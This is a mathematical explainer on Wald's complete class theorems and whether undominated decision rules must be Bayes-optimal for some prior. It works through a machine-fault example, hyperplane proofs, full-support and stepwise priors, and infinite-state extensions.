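# Complete class theorems as arguments that rational agents must be Bayesian

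## What makes one decision rule better than another?

Complete class theorems are results in statistical decision theory, which studies rules for choosing actions on uncertain evidence. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, proved the first of them in the 1940s. They show that, under certain conditions, if no alternative improves on a decision rule across all possible states of the world, that rule is the best one for some assignment of probabilities to those states. People often cite the theorems as proof that a rational agent, or a sufficiently capable AI, must act like a Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with probabilities for the possible states of the world, revises them by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best expected result. How far the theorems support that conclusion depends on what "improves on" means, which Wald defined precisely.

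### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose a factory operator has a machine that is either sound or faulty. Before deciding whether to run or stop it, the operator can apply a test that sounds an alarm with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. Stopping a sound machine incurs a loss of 1 (from lost production, say), and running a faulty one incurs a loss of 4. Running a sound machine or stopping a faulty one incurs no loss.

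The example has every component of a statistical decision problem listed in *Decision Theory Basics* (Nobel, 2025). A *state* $\theta$, which statisticians usually call a parameter, is one possible description of everything about the world that matters to the decision. Here the states are "sound" and "faulty". An *observation* $x$ is what the decision maker sees, here an alarm or silence. The *likelihood* $P(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability of an observation given a state. An alarm has likelihood 0.8 given a fault, but the probability of a fault given an alarm can differ because it also depends on how common faults are, which the example has not yet specified.

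The problem also includes the *actions*, run and stop, and the *loss* $L(\theta, a)$, a number for how bad action $a$ is in state $\theta$. The losses come from outside the theory. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) recounts that Wald held that choosing them was not a mathematical or statistical question, and that money would often serve as the measure.

A *decision rule*, or policy, specifies which action to take, or the probability of taking each action, after each possible observation. The operator chooses the rule before seeing the test result. With two observations and two actions, there are four rules that don't randomize: always run, always stop, follow the test (stop on an alarm, run on silence), and do the opposite of the test.

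The same scheme fits much larger problems. *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making* (Neyman, 1962) gives the example of a buyer who inspects a few items from a large delivery, counts the defective ones, and accepts or rejects the lot. The state is the number of defective items in the whole lot. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2017) explains that the standard branches of statistics differ mainly in their actions. In estimation the action is to name a value for the unknown quantity, and in hypothesis testing it is to pick one of several sets of values.

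### Risk

Under a given rule the action depends on the observation, and the observation is partly a matter of chance. Averaging the loss over that chance gives the *risk* of the rule $\delta$ in the state $\theta$:

$$R(\theta, \delta) = \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\, L(\theta, \delta(x)).$$

If the rule itself randomises, the average runs over the randomisation too.

Suppose the operator follows the test. When the machine is sound, the test gives a false alarm with probability 0.2 and the operator stops the machine at a loss of 1, so the risk is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. When it is faulty, the test misses the fault with probability 0.2 and the operator runs the machine at a loss of 4, so the risk is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. An operator who does the opposite of what the test indicates stops a sound machine with probability 0.8, for a risk of 0.8, and runs a faulty one with probability 0.8, for a risk of 3.2. The other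 two rules ignore the test, so their risks equal their losses.

| Rule | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 4 |
| Always stop | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the test | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Each rule has two risks, one per state, and the calculation does not average over the states. Brown (2000), in *An Essay on Statistical Decision Theory*, notes that this caused a good deal of confusion in the early years and still does. Computing the risk as if the state had a particular value does not assume a long run of machines that are all faulty, or any particular frequency of faults. The figure of 0.8 for a faulty machine is right whether faults are rare or common.

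Neyman thought this way of calculating was the breakthrough of 1930s statistics. The action is random because it is a function of the random observation, and the likelihoods alone determine its distribution in each state. Statisticians could therefore compare rules by their errors without first agreeing on how probable the states were.

### Dominance

One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible*, or undominated, if no available rule dominates it.

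Following the test dominates doing the opposite because its risk is lower on both sound machines (0.2 against 0.8) and faulty ones (0.8 against 3.2). An operator who ignores the test and stops the machine at random with probability 0.8 has a risk of 0.8 in both states, which equals the opposite rule's risk on sound machines and is far below it on faulty ones. Neither "always run" nor "always stop" dominates the opposite rule by itself, but this mixture of them does, which is Rougier's reason for counting randomised rules among the available ones.

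The other three rules survive even when the operator may randomise. Let $a$ be the probability of stopping after an alarm and $b$ the probability of stopping after silence. Any rule then has these risks:

$$R(\text{sound}) = 0.2a + 0.8b, \qquad R(\text{faulty}) = 4 - 3.2a - 0.8b.$$

The risk on a sound machine is zero only if $a = b = 0$, so every alternative to "always run" does worse in that state and cannot dominate it. Likewise, the risk on a faulty machine is zero only if $a = b = 1$, so no rule dominates "always stop". A rule at least as good as following the test in both states would need $0.2a + 0.8b \le 0.2$ and $3.2a + 0.8b \ge 3.2$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $3a \ge 3$, so $a = 1$, and the first inequality then gives $b = 0$. These values describe the rule of following the test, so no other rule dominates it.

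So dominance eliminates one of the four rules and doesn't rank the other three. "Always run" beats following the test by 0.2 if the machine is sound and loses to it by 3.2 if the machine is faulty. Most people would give the second difference more weight, but dominance never trades a gain in one state against a loss in another. It therefore doesn't count running every machine, regardless of the alarm, as a mistake.

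An admissible rule does not necessarily dominate an inadmissible one, and Rougier warns against inferring that it does. "Always stop" is admissible and "do the opposite" is not, but an operator who switches from "do the opposite" to "always stop" does worse on sound machines (1 against 0.8). A different rule is better than "do the opposite" in every respect.

### Priors and worst cases

To choose among admissible rules one needs some way of weighing the states against each other. A *prior* is a probability distribution over states, fixed before any observation. It has *full support* if it gives every state a probability above zero. With a prior $\pi$ in hand, each rule's list of risks collapses into a single number, its average risk:

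$$r(\pi, \delta) = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\, R(\theta, \delta).$$

A rule that makes this number as small as possible is *Bayes-optimal* for $\pi$. (Statisticians usually say "Bayes rule", which is easy to confuse with Bayes' theorem.)

If one machine in ten is faulty, following the test has an average risk of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, against 0.4 for always running, 0.9 for always stopping and 1.04 for doing the opposite of the test, so following the test is best. If six in ten are faulty, the average risks are 0.56 for following the test, 2.4 for always running, 0.4 for always stopping and 2.24 for doing the opposite, so the operator should stop every machine without looking at the test. Choosing randomly among the rules cannot do better than the best single rule, because the average risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the average risks of the rules it mixes.

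The operator can reach the same answer by waiting for the test and then using Bayes' theorem. With a prior probability of 0.1 for a fault, an alarm raises that probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Running the machine then has an expected loss of 1.23 and stopping it 0.69, so the operator stops it. If there is no alarm, the probability of a fault falls to about 0.03 and the expected losses are 0.11 for running and 0.97 for stopping, so the operator runs it. These choices together are the rule of following the test. Rougier proves more generally that, with finitely many actions, taking the action with the lowest expected loss after each observation yields a rule with the lowest average risk. This result connects updating beliefs to a criterion defined only by a prior and a list of risks.

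Sometimes the prior comes from the problem itself. Neyman's example is an organism that carries one dominant and one recessive gene and fertilises itself. If an offspring shows the dominant trait, Mendel's laws give it a probability of 1/3 of having two dominant genes and 2/3 of being a hybrid like its parent. Neyman thought such cases were rare. There was no comparable chance mechanism for the number of defective items in a delivery, and treating that number as random took, in his words, "some violence against common sense".

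The *minimax* rule is the one whose highest risk over all states is as low as possible. It needs no prior. Among the four deterministic rules for the machine, following the test has the lowest worst-case risk, 0.8. The operator can reduce this to 0.5 by randomising. If she always stops the machine after an alarm, and stops it with probability 0.375 after silence, the risk is 0.5 in both states. No rule has a lower worst case, because a rule's highest risk is never below its average risk, and when the two states are equally probable no rule has an average risk below 0.5.

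A minimax rule, which minimizes the worst-case risk, can have a much higher risk than another rule in other cases. Robbins (1951), in a review of Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered estimating the probability of success from a series of trials. The usual estimate is the observed proportion of successes. For 100 trials, the formulas he quotes give the minimax estimate a risk of about 0.0021 whatever the true probability. The usual estimate has a slightly higher risk, 0.0025, when the true probability is one half, but only 0.0009 when it is 0.1. Robbins found it very hard to believe that the minimax estimate was better. He suspected that most statisticians had some vague sense of which states were likely, and that it was too useful to ignore even if they couldn't write it down as a prior.

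A *complete class* is a set of rules such that every rule outside it is dominated by one inside it. Among the four deterministic rules, the three admissible ones form a complete class, because following the test dominates the only rule left out. The set of all four is also complete, because it leaves no rule out. The set containing only "follow the test" is not complete, because that rule dominates neither "always run" nor "always stop". A decision maker loses nothing by searching only within a complete class, but the search may still be long. Robbins remarked that even the smallest complete class is usually too large to hand over to an experimenter without some further criterion.

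### Wald and the game against Nature

Wald (1902–1950) trained as a geometer in Vienna and left Austria in the summer of 1938, after the Nazi takeover. By September, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, he was studying statistics at Columbia. Statistics then had separate theories for estimating unknown quantities and for testing hypotheses. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had already taught statisticians to judge tests by their probabilities of error, and Brown notes that Wald saw his own theory as a generalisation of theirs. In a 1939 paper, Wald treated estimation and testing as special cases of a single decision problem. The paper contains loss, risk, admissibility and the minimax criterion, though not always under those names, as Schneeweiss (2005) notes in *Abraham Wald*. During the war Wald worked on quality control for military supplies, where inspectors needed to know how soon they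 could stop testing, and he developed a theory of experiments whose length depends on the results so far.

In 1945, a year after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, Wald recast the decision problem as a two-person zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The statistician picks a rule, "Nature" picks a state, and the risk is the statistician's expected loss. (How much Wald's minimax idea of 1939 owed to a 1928 paper by von Neumann is disputed, according to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008).) Nature isn't actually trying to win, and Wald, as quoted by Giocoli, claimed only that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it were. In 1947 he published a general formulation of the decision problem together with a complete class theorem. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision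 Functions*, derived his main results again from weaker assumptions, and a book with the same title followed in 1950. In the game, a prior is a mixed strategy for Nature, a way of picking the state at random, and a Bayes-optimal rule is the statistician's best reply to it.

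## Why is every undominated rule optimal for some prior?

The machine operator has three undominated deterministic rules, which dominance cannot rank: always run, always stop, and follow the test. Each is Bayes-optimal for some prior, while the dominated rule, doing the opposite of the test, is not Bayes-optimal for any prior. The complete class theorem generalizes this pattern. A *supporting prior* of an admissible rule is a prior for which that rule is Bayes-optimal, and in the machine example we can find all the supporting priors with a little algebra.

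### The operator's supporting priors

Let $p$ be the prior probability of a fault. Weighting each rule's two risks by $1-p$ and $p$ gives its average risk.

| Rule | Average risk | Bayes-optimal when |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | $4p$ | $p \le 1/17$ |
| Follow the test | $0.2 + 0.6p$ | $1/17 \le p \le 1/2$ |
| Always stop | $1 - p$ | $p \ge 1/2$ |
| Do the opposite of the test | $0.8 + 2.4p$ | never |

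The boundaries are where neighbouring rules have equal average risk. Solving $4p = 0.2 + 0.6p$ gives $p = 1/17$, and solving $0.2 + 0.6p = 1 - p$ gives $p = 1/2$. The opposite rule has four times the average risk of following the test for every $p$, so it is not optimal for any prior.

The boundaries follow from Bayes' theorem. If the operator's probability of a fault after the test is $q$, running the machine has an expected loss of $4q$ and stopping it $1-q$, so she should stop it when $q$ is above 1/5. If $p = 1/17$, an alarm raises the probability of a fault to exactly 1/5, so for any smaller $p$ she should run the machine even after an alarm. If $p = 1/2$, silence lowers the probability to 1/5, so for any larger $p$ she should stop the machine even after silence.

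Randomised rules have supporting priors too, but often only one. The minimax rule has a risk of 0.5 in both states, and its only supporting prior is $p = 1/2$. Under that prior, following the test and always stopping also have an average risk of 0.5, and so does every mixture of the two. "Optimal for some prior" therefore means that no rule does better under that prior, though others may do just as well.

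### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the decision maker may randomise. Then every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

The proof is geometrical. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give a careful version, and Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, gives a shorter one that the steps below mostly follow. With states $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, a rule's risks form a list of $k$ numbers,

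$$r(\delta) = \big(R(\theta_1, \delta), \dots, R(\theta_k, \delta)\big),$$

which is a point in $k$-dimensional space. The *risk set* $S$ contains the points of all available rules. For the machine it is a region of the plane, with the risk on a sound machine along one axis and the risk on a faulty one along the other. Lower is better on both.

Randomising makes $S$ convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the decision maker follows $\delta_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\delta_2$ otherwise, her risk vector is $\lambda r(\delta_1) + (1 - \lambda) r(\delta_2)$, which moves along the segment from $r(\delta_2)$ to $r(\delta_1)$ as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. The machine's risk set is a parallelogram whose corners are the risk vectors of the four deterministic rules.

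Take an admissible rule $\delta^*$ with risk vector $r^*$. Let $Q$ be the set of all points that improve on $r^*$, meaning that no coordinate is higher and at least one is lower. A rule with its risk vector in $Q$ would dominate $\delta^*$, so $S$ and $Q$ have no point in common. $Q$ is also convex, since a mixture of two improvements on $r^*$ is again an improvement.

The separating hyperplane theorem applies to any two non-empty convex sets in $k$-dimensional space that have no point in common. It guarantees a hyperplane (a line in the plane, a plane in three dimensions) with one set on each side, although either set may touch it. In symbols, there are weights $w = (w_1, \dots, w_k)$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that

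$$w \cdot y \;\le\; c \;\le\; w \cdot s \qquad \text{for every } y \text{ in } Q \text{ and every } s \text{ in } S,$$

where $w \cdot y$ stands for $w_1 y_1 + \dots + w_k y_k$. The point $r^*$ belongs to $S$, so $w \cdot r^* \ge c$. But there are points of $Q$ as close to $r^*$ as one likes (lower every coordinate by a tiny amount), so $w \cdot r^* \le c$ as well. The hyperplane therefore passes through $r^*$, and

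$$w \cdot r^* \le w \cdot r(\delta) \qquad \text{for every available rule } \delta.$$

This looks like a statement about average risk, except that some of the weights might be negative. To show that none are, we lower the $j$-th coordinate of $r^*$ by some $t > 0$ and leave the others alone. The new point is in $Q$, so its weighted sum is at most $c$, the weighted sum at $r^*$. Lowering the coordinate changed the sum by $-t w_j$, so $-t w_j \le 0$ and therefore $w_j \ge 0$.

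What remains is scaling. The weights are non-negative and at least one is positive, so their total $W$ is positive. Set $\pi(\theta_j) = w_j / W$. These numbers are non-negative and sum to one, which makes $\pi$ a prior, and dividing the last inequality by $W$ gives $r(\pi, \delta^*) \le r(\pi, \delta)$ for every $\delta$. That is the definition of a Bayes-optimal rule. ∎

In the machine example, a prior $p$ corresponds to separating lines of slope $-(1-p)/p$. At the corner for following the test, a line can touch the parallelogram without cutting into it if its slope is anywhere from −16, the slope of the edge towards "always run", to −1, the slope of the edge towards "always stop". These slopes correspond to $p = 1/17$ and $p = 1/2$, the same range as in the table. The minimax rule has a single supporting prior because it lies on an edge, away from the corners, where only one line touches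 the parallelogram without cutting into it.

The argument used the finite number of states, because it took place in $k$-dimensional space, and it used convexity. It did not use the finite number of observations or actions. Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, accordingly states the result for finitely many states with no condition on the shape of the risk set. (With infinitely many states, the separation step needs further assumptions.)

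### Why the decision maker has to be able to randomise

Without randomisation the risk set is made up of separate points, and the theorem fails. Demski gives an example with two possible worlds and three options, whose gains in those worlds are (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1). Neither of the lopsided options dominates the middle one, because (1, 10) is worse in the first world and (10, 1) is worse in the second. Yet no prior makes the middle option optimal. If the first world has probability $q$, the lopsided options have expected values of $10 - 9q$ and $1 + 9q$. These add up to 11, so at least one of them is always 5.5 or more, while the middle option is worth 2.

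Tossing a fair coin to choose between the lopsided options gives an expected payoff of 5.5 in each world, which dominates the middle option's (2, 2). Any mixture that gives each lopsided option a probability of at least 1/9 also dominates it. Once such mixtures are available, the middle option is no longer admissible, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

The size of the gap depends on how lopsided the alternatives are. Suppose the middle option is instead worth $v$ in both worlds. Among deterministic options it is undominated as soon as $v$ is above 1, but it is optimal for some prior only if $v$ is at least 5.5. An agent who can't or won't randomise could choose it at any value between those two, and no other deterministic option would be better in both worlds. A separate question is whether the appeal to coins with known probabilities already assumes part of what the theorem is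 supposed to establish. That question comes up again with the theorem's other premises.

Randomising does not always help, though. Suppose the machine operator tosses a fair coin to choose between always running and always stopping. Both rules are admissible, but the mixture has risks of 0.5 on sound machines and 2 on faulty ones, so the minimax rule, with 0.5 on both, dominates it. Under any prior, the mixture's expected risk is the average of the two rules' expected risks, so it can equal the minimum only if both of theirs do. "Always run" is optimal only if $p \le 1/17$ and "always stop" only if $p \ge 1/2$, so no prior makes both optimal, and the mixture is therefore not optimal for any prior.

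Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, start from this difficulty when they ask how to combine the recommendations of several experts. They propose averaging the experts' priors rather than their recommendations. If one expert puts the probability of a fault at 0.04 and recommends always running, and another puts it at 0.6 and recommends always stopping, the equally weighted average is 0.32. The best rule for that prior is to follow the test, which neither expert recommended.

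### From single rules to complete classes

The result so far applies to each admissible rule individually. A complete class also requires that every rule outside the class be dominated by a rule inside it. The proof of this does use the fact that there are finitely many observations and actions. There are then only finitely many deterministic rules, so the risk set is the convex hull of finitely many points and contains its boundary.

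Every inadmissible rule is dominated by an admissible one. If an inadmissible rule has risk vector $r$, then among the available risk vectors that are no higher than $r$ in any state, there is one whose coordinates have the smallest sum, because the set is closed and bounded. A rule with this risk vector is admissible, since any rule that dominated it would also have risks no higher than $r$ and would have a smaller sum. It also dominates the original rule, which had a dominating rule and so cannot have the smallest sum itself. Since every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, the Bayes-optimal rules form a complete class.

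This second half can fail when there are infinitely many actions, even with a single state. Suppose the actions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action $n$ has a loss of $1/n$. Each action is worse than the next, and any mixture of them is worse than some later action, so no rule is admissible or Bayes-optimal. It is vacuously true that every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal, but the Bayes-optimal rules are not a complete class because there aren't any. Chaganty's version of the complete class theorem excludes such cases by requiring the risk set to have a lower boundary and to contain it.

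Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi define a class as complete if it contains all the admissible rules, which is weaker than the standard definition. For the numbered actions, the empty class meets this definition, although it leaves the decision maker with nothing to choose.

A class is *essentially complete* if for every rule outside it there is one inside whose risk is no higher in any state. Completeness also requires the inside rule's risk to be strictly lower in some state. If the operator had two stop buttons that did the same thing, a class that contained only rules for the left-hand button could be essentially complete. It would not be complete, because nothing would dominate an admissible rule that used the right-hand button. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) surveys theorems of Wald's, some of which show that the Bayes-optimal rules are complete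 and others only that they are essentially complete. The difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about risk.

A class is *minimal complete* if it is complete and no proper subclass of it is complete. If such a class exists, it consists of exactly the admissible rules. Every complete class contains all the admissible rules, because it must contain a rule that dominates each rule it leaves out, and no rule dominates an admissible one. A minimal complete class contains no other rules.

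In the machine example, the minimal complete class contains every rule on the two lower edges of the parallelogram. It is larger than the set of three deterministic rules, which was complete only among deterministic rules. Every rule in the class either never stops the machine after silence or always stops it after an alarm, so the operator may randomise after one of the two observations but not both.

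### When a Bayes-optimal rule is admissible

Conversely, any rule that is Bayes-optimal for a full-support prior is undominated. Suppose a rule $\delta'$ dominated such a rule $\delta$. Then $\delta'$ would have no higher risk than $\delta$ in any state and lower risk in at least one. The prior gives that state positive probability, so $\delta'$ would have lower average risk than $\delta$, which contradicts the optimality of $\delta$.

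The proof breaks down if the prior gives some state a probability of zero, because an improvement in that state doesn't affect the average. Suppose the operator has a third action, running the machine with its safety guard off, with a loss of 0 if the machine is sound and 5 if it is faulty. Always running with the guard has risks of 0 and 4, so it dominates always running without the guard, which has risks of 0 and 5. But if the operator is certain that the machine is sound, both rules have an average risk of 0, which no rule can improve on, so the dominated rule is Bayes-optimal for her prior.

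Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) point out in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* that even if a prior gives some state probability zero, its optimal rule is admissible if it is unique. A rule that dominated it would have an average risk at least as low and so would also be optimal, contradicting uniqueness. In the original problem, without the option of removing the guard, "always run" is the only optimal rule at $p = 0$, so it is admissible.

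Every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and every rule that is Bayes-optimal for a full-support prior is admissible. These results don't together show that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior, because the prior in the first result may not have full support. Demski originally stated the theorem as that equivalence.

### The probability of zero

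A commenter on Demski's post, jessicata, found a gap in its proof. Suppose a decision maker forecasts a probability $f$ that a coin will land heads, and her loss is the squared error, which is $f^2$ if the coin lands tails and $(1-f)^2$ if it lands heads. (The comment swaps these two losses, which doesn't affect the point.) The forecast $f = 0$ is admissible, because it has no loss if the coin lands tails and every other forecast has some. But if the prior probability of heads is $q$, the best forecast is $f = q$, so a forecast of 0 is optimal only for the prior that gives heads a probability of 0.

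Demski had assumed that the weights were positive. He agreed that the hyperplane argument shows only that they are at least zero, and weakened the theorem to "some prior". He suspected that the version with positive weights might still be true with finitely many actions, since he couldn't see how to build a counterexample in that case, but he did not know how to prove it.

The stronger version is true when there are finitely many states, observations and actions. Duanmu and colleagues quote it from a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and Girshick. If there are finitely many states and every rule is a mixture of rules from one finite set, then each admissible rule is optimal for some prior that gives every state positive probability. The result depends on the rate at which the decision maker can trade risk in one state for risk in another.

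Raising the forecast from 0 to a small number $f$ increases the risk by $f^2$ if the coin lands tails and reduces it by $2f - f^2$ if it lands heads. The reduction is $2/f - 1$ times the increase. This ratio is 199 at $f = 0.01$ and 1,999 at $f = 0.001$, and it grows without limit as $f$ approaches 0. So if the probability of heads is above zero, however small, some small increase in the forecast lowers the expected risk.

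If the forecaster can only announce whole percentages, the best trade available from a forecast of 0 is to move to 1%, which removes 199 units of risk under heads for each unit it adds under tails. A forecast of 0 is therefore optimal for any probability of heads up to 0.005. Similarly, for the operator who always runs the machine, the best trade is to start following the test, which removes 16 units of risk on faulty machines for each unit it adds on sound ones. Always running the machine is therefore optimal for any prior probability of a fault up to 1/17, including positive ones.

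The general proof is geometric. Let $r_1, \dots, r_m$ be the corners of the risk set and $r^*$ the risk vector of an admissible rule. Let $C$ be the set of all non-negative combinations of the differences $r_i - r^*$. The nonzero vectors in $C$ are the directions in which the decision maker can move away from $r^*$. None of them has all its coordinates at or below zero, because a short enough step from $r^*$ along such a vector would reach a rule that dominates the original one.

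Let $T$ be the set of vectors that have no positive coordinate and whose coordinates sum to −1. $C$ and $T$ have no point in common. $C$ is closed, because finitely many vectors generate it, and $T$ is closed and bounded. A hyperplane therefore strictly separates the two sets, so there are weights $w$ and a number $c$ with $w \cdot t < c < w \cdot v$ for every $t$ in $T$ and $v$ in $C$.

Since $C$ contains the zero vector, $c$ is negative. No $v$ in $C$ can have a negative $w \cdot v$, because a large enough multiple of $v$ is also in $C$ and would fall below $c$. So $w \cdot r^* \le w \cdot r_i$ for every corner, and the rule minimises the weighted sum of risks. The vector with −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere belongs to $T$, so $-w_j < c < 0$, and $w_j$ is strictly positive. Dividing by the total gives a full-support prior. ∎

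The proof fails in the forecasting problem because the set of directions away from the forecast of 0 is not closed. These directions come arbitrarily close to a pure reduction in the risk under heads but never reach it, so there is no gap between the two sets.

This can happen even with finitely many actions. Suppose the operator still has two actions but has a gauge instead of the alarm. Its readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 if the machine is sound and an equally wide one centred on 1 if it is faulty. Higher readings are stronger evidence of a fault, without limit, so for any prior probability of a fault above zero, some readings are high enough to make stopping the better choice. "Always run" is therefore optimal only if that probability is zero. It is still admissible, because any rule with a positive chance of stopping a sound machine has a higher risk in that state.

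*Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) is about exactly which rules are admissible, since the minimal complete class consists of the admissible rules. The rest of the title restricts the paper to finitely many distributions, which correspond to states, and finitely many decisions, which correspond to actions. The title places no limit on the number of observations, so the setting includes the gauge example, which has two distributions and two decisions. "Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior" therefore cannot be the right description of admissibility for the whole of that setting, even though the title seems to suggest the neat equivalence.

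### Priors in sequence

Economists face the same geometry when they ask which outcomes for a group are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. People take the place of states, and the weights on their utilities take the place of the prior. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the same mismatch. Maximising a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights on everyone always gives a Pareto-optimal outcome but misses some of them, while allowing zero weights includes them all but also some outcomes that aren't Pareto optimal. The paper also finds that positive weights are enough to reach every Pareto-optimal outcome when people's utilities are concave and piecewise linear over a set of choices with flat faces, which is the economic counterpart of a risk set with finitely many corners.

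Taking limits nearly fixes the mismatch. The forecast of 0 is the limit of the forecasts 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, each of which is optimal for a full-support prior. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that every undominated point is a limit of this kind. Every such limit is also undominated when there are two people or two states, but not always when there are three. Che and colleagues adapt an example in which a sequence of outcomes, each optimal for positive weights, approaches utilities of (0, 1, 0), although (0, 1, 1) is available and dominates it.

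They show that an outcome is Pareto optimal if and only if it remains after a finite number of rounds, each of which maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities among the outcomes that tied for best in the round before. The early rounds may give some people zero weight, but the last must give everyone positive weight. The number of rounds never has to exceed the number of people. For decision rules, the weights in each round form a prior, and the last prior must have full support.

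For example, the operator with the gauge might also be able to take the guard off. She starts with a prior that assigns probability 1 to the machine being sound. Under that prior, all the rules that never stop the machine tie, with or without the guard. She then breaks the tie with any full-support prior, which leaves only the rule of always running the machine with the guard on. The two priors in sequence therefore select a rule that no single full-support prior makes optimal.

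Statisticians had used the same device decades earlier. Hsuan (1979), in *A Stepwise Bayesian Procedure*, observed that many appealing admissible estimates are not the unique optimum for any one prior, and proposed applying priors in steps. This procedure yields every admissible estimate when there are finitely many states and the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is. Under such a loss, the average of two different estimates always has a lower loss than the average of their losses. Brown (1981), in *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*, found a stepwise complete class for most estimation problems with finitely many possible observations, and showed that it is minimal if the loss is strictly convex.

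## Does the result hold when there are infinitely many possible states?

The result holds under extra conditions and can fail without them. Most statistical problems have infinitely many states. For example, if the machine operator wants to estimate how often her machine fails, the state can be any number from 0 to 1. Wald proved complete class theorems for such problems, but he assumed that the states form a compact set and that risks vary continuously with the state.

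Roughly, a set is *compact* if, for any chosen distance, some finite collection of its members comes within that distance of every other member, and if no sequence of members approaches a point outside the set. The set of numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, is compact. The whole number line is not compact, because no finite collection comes close to every number. The set of numbers from 0 to 1 without 0 is not compact either, because 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach 0. Continuity means that a small change in the state makes only a small change in a rule's risk.

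*Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2018) describes the idea of Wald's proof as approximating an infinite game by a finite one. Take an admissible rule $\delta^*$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the risks of all rules vary continuously at a common rate, there is a finite grid of states such that every state has a grid point where each rule's risk differs by at most $\varepsilon$. A rule that beat $\delta^*$ by more than $2\varepsilon$ at every grid point would beat it in every state, which is impossible because $\delta^*$ is admissible. The hyperplane argument for finitely many states therefore gives a prior on the grid under which the average risk of $\delta^*$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible.

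Repeating this with finer grids and smaller tolerances gives a sequence of priors. Because the states form a compact set, a subsequence converges to a prior on that set. The risks are continuous, so the average risks converge too, and no rule has a lower average risk than $\delta^*$ under the limiting prior.

The common rate is a strong assumption, and Duanmu and Roy proved the result without it in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. They showed that if the states form a compact set and each rule's risk is continuous, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

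### An admissible rule with no supporting prior

Suppose a forecaster sees one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, where $0 < p \le 1$. She then estimates $p$, and her loss is the squared error. One rule is to always answer 0. No other rule dominates this one, even though she knows that $p$ is not 0.

Its risk is $p^2$. Suppose another rule answers $a$ after tails and $b$ after heads. If $a$ is above zero, then for very small $p$ the coin almost always lands tails and the risk is close to $a^2$, which is more than $p^2$. If $a$ is zero and $b$ is not, the risk exceeds $p^2$ by $pb(b - 2p)$, which is positive whenever $p$ is below $b/2$. Either way the alternative does worse for some small $p$. (Randomising doesn't help, because squared error is strictly convex.)

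Yet the rule is not Bayes-optimal for any prior. Heads has positive probability under every prior, because $p$ is never 0. After heads, the best answer is the posterior mean of $p$, which is above 0.

The limiting step of the proof fails here. If the forecaster is certain that $p$ is 0.1, answering 0 has an average risk of 0.01, and if she is certain that $p$ is 0.001, the average risk is 0.000001. The lowest possible average risk is 0 in both cases, so answering 0 comes as close to optimal as one likes as $p$ shrinks. But these priors converge on certainty that $p = 0$, which is not a possible state. Duanmu and Roy, who give the example, make the states compact by relabelling them so that the label 0 stands for a coin that always lands heads. The priors then converge on certainty about a possible state, but the risk of answering 0 jumps there from almost 0 to 1, so continuity fails instead.

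### Rules that are almost Bayes-optimal

Wald's own solution was to require slightly less than optimality. A rule is *extended Bayes* if, for every tolerance above zero, there is a prior under which the rule's average risk is within that tolerance of the lowest possible. The prior can vary with the tolerance. The calculation above shows that answering 0 is extended Bayes. The extended Bayes rules form an essentially complete class if the set of rules is compact in a suitable sense, even when the set of states is not.

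A more familiar case is a quantity $\theta$ that can be any number, and an instrument whose error follows a bell curve with variance 1. Under squared error, the obvious estimate is the reading $x$ itself, which has a risk of 1 in every state. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance $k^2$, the best estimate is slightly closer to 0:

$$\frac{k^2}{k^2+1}\,x.$$

Its average risk is $k^2/(k^2+1)$, so the plain reading's average risk exceeds the minimum by $1/(k^2+1)$, which is about 0.01 for $k = 10$ and 0.0001 for $k = 100$. The plain reading is admissible and extended Bayes, but no prior makes it exactly optimal. Someone who uses it is "Bayesian" only in the sense that, for any tolerance, she acts almost as a person with some very spread-out prior would.

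A related repair compares actions instead of average risks. As $k$ grows, the factor $k^2/(k^2+1)$ approaches 1, so for each reading the Bayes-optimal estimate approaches $x$. Lawrence Brown proved that every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules in this sense, provided that every observation is possible in every state and that the loss is strictly convex and grows without bound as the action becomes more extreme. According to Owhadi and Scovel, Lucien Le Cam had earlier removed the requirements that the set of actions be compact and the losses finite, though his approach was more abstract. Statisticians still use the limiting form. For example, *Universal priors* (2026) relies on it in a proof about a standard empirical Bayes estimator, which estimates the prior from the same data.

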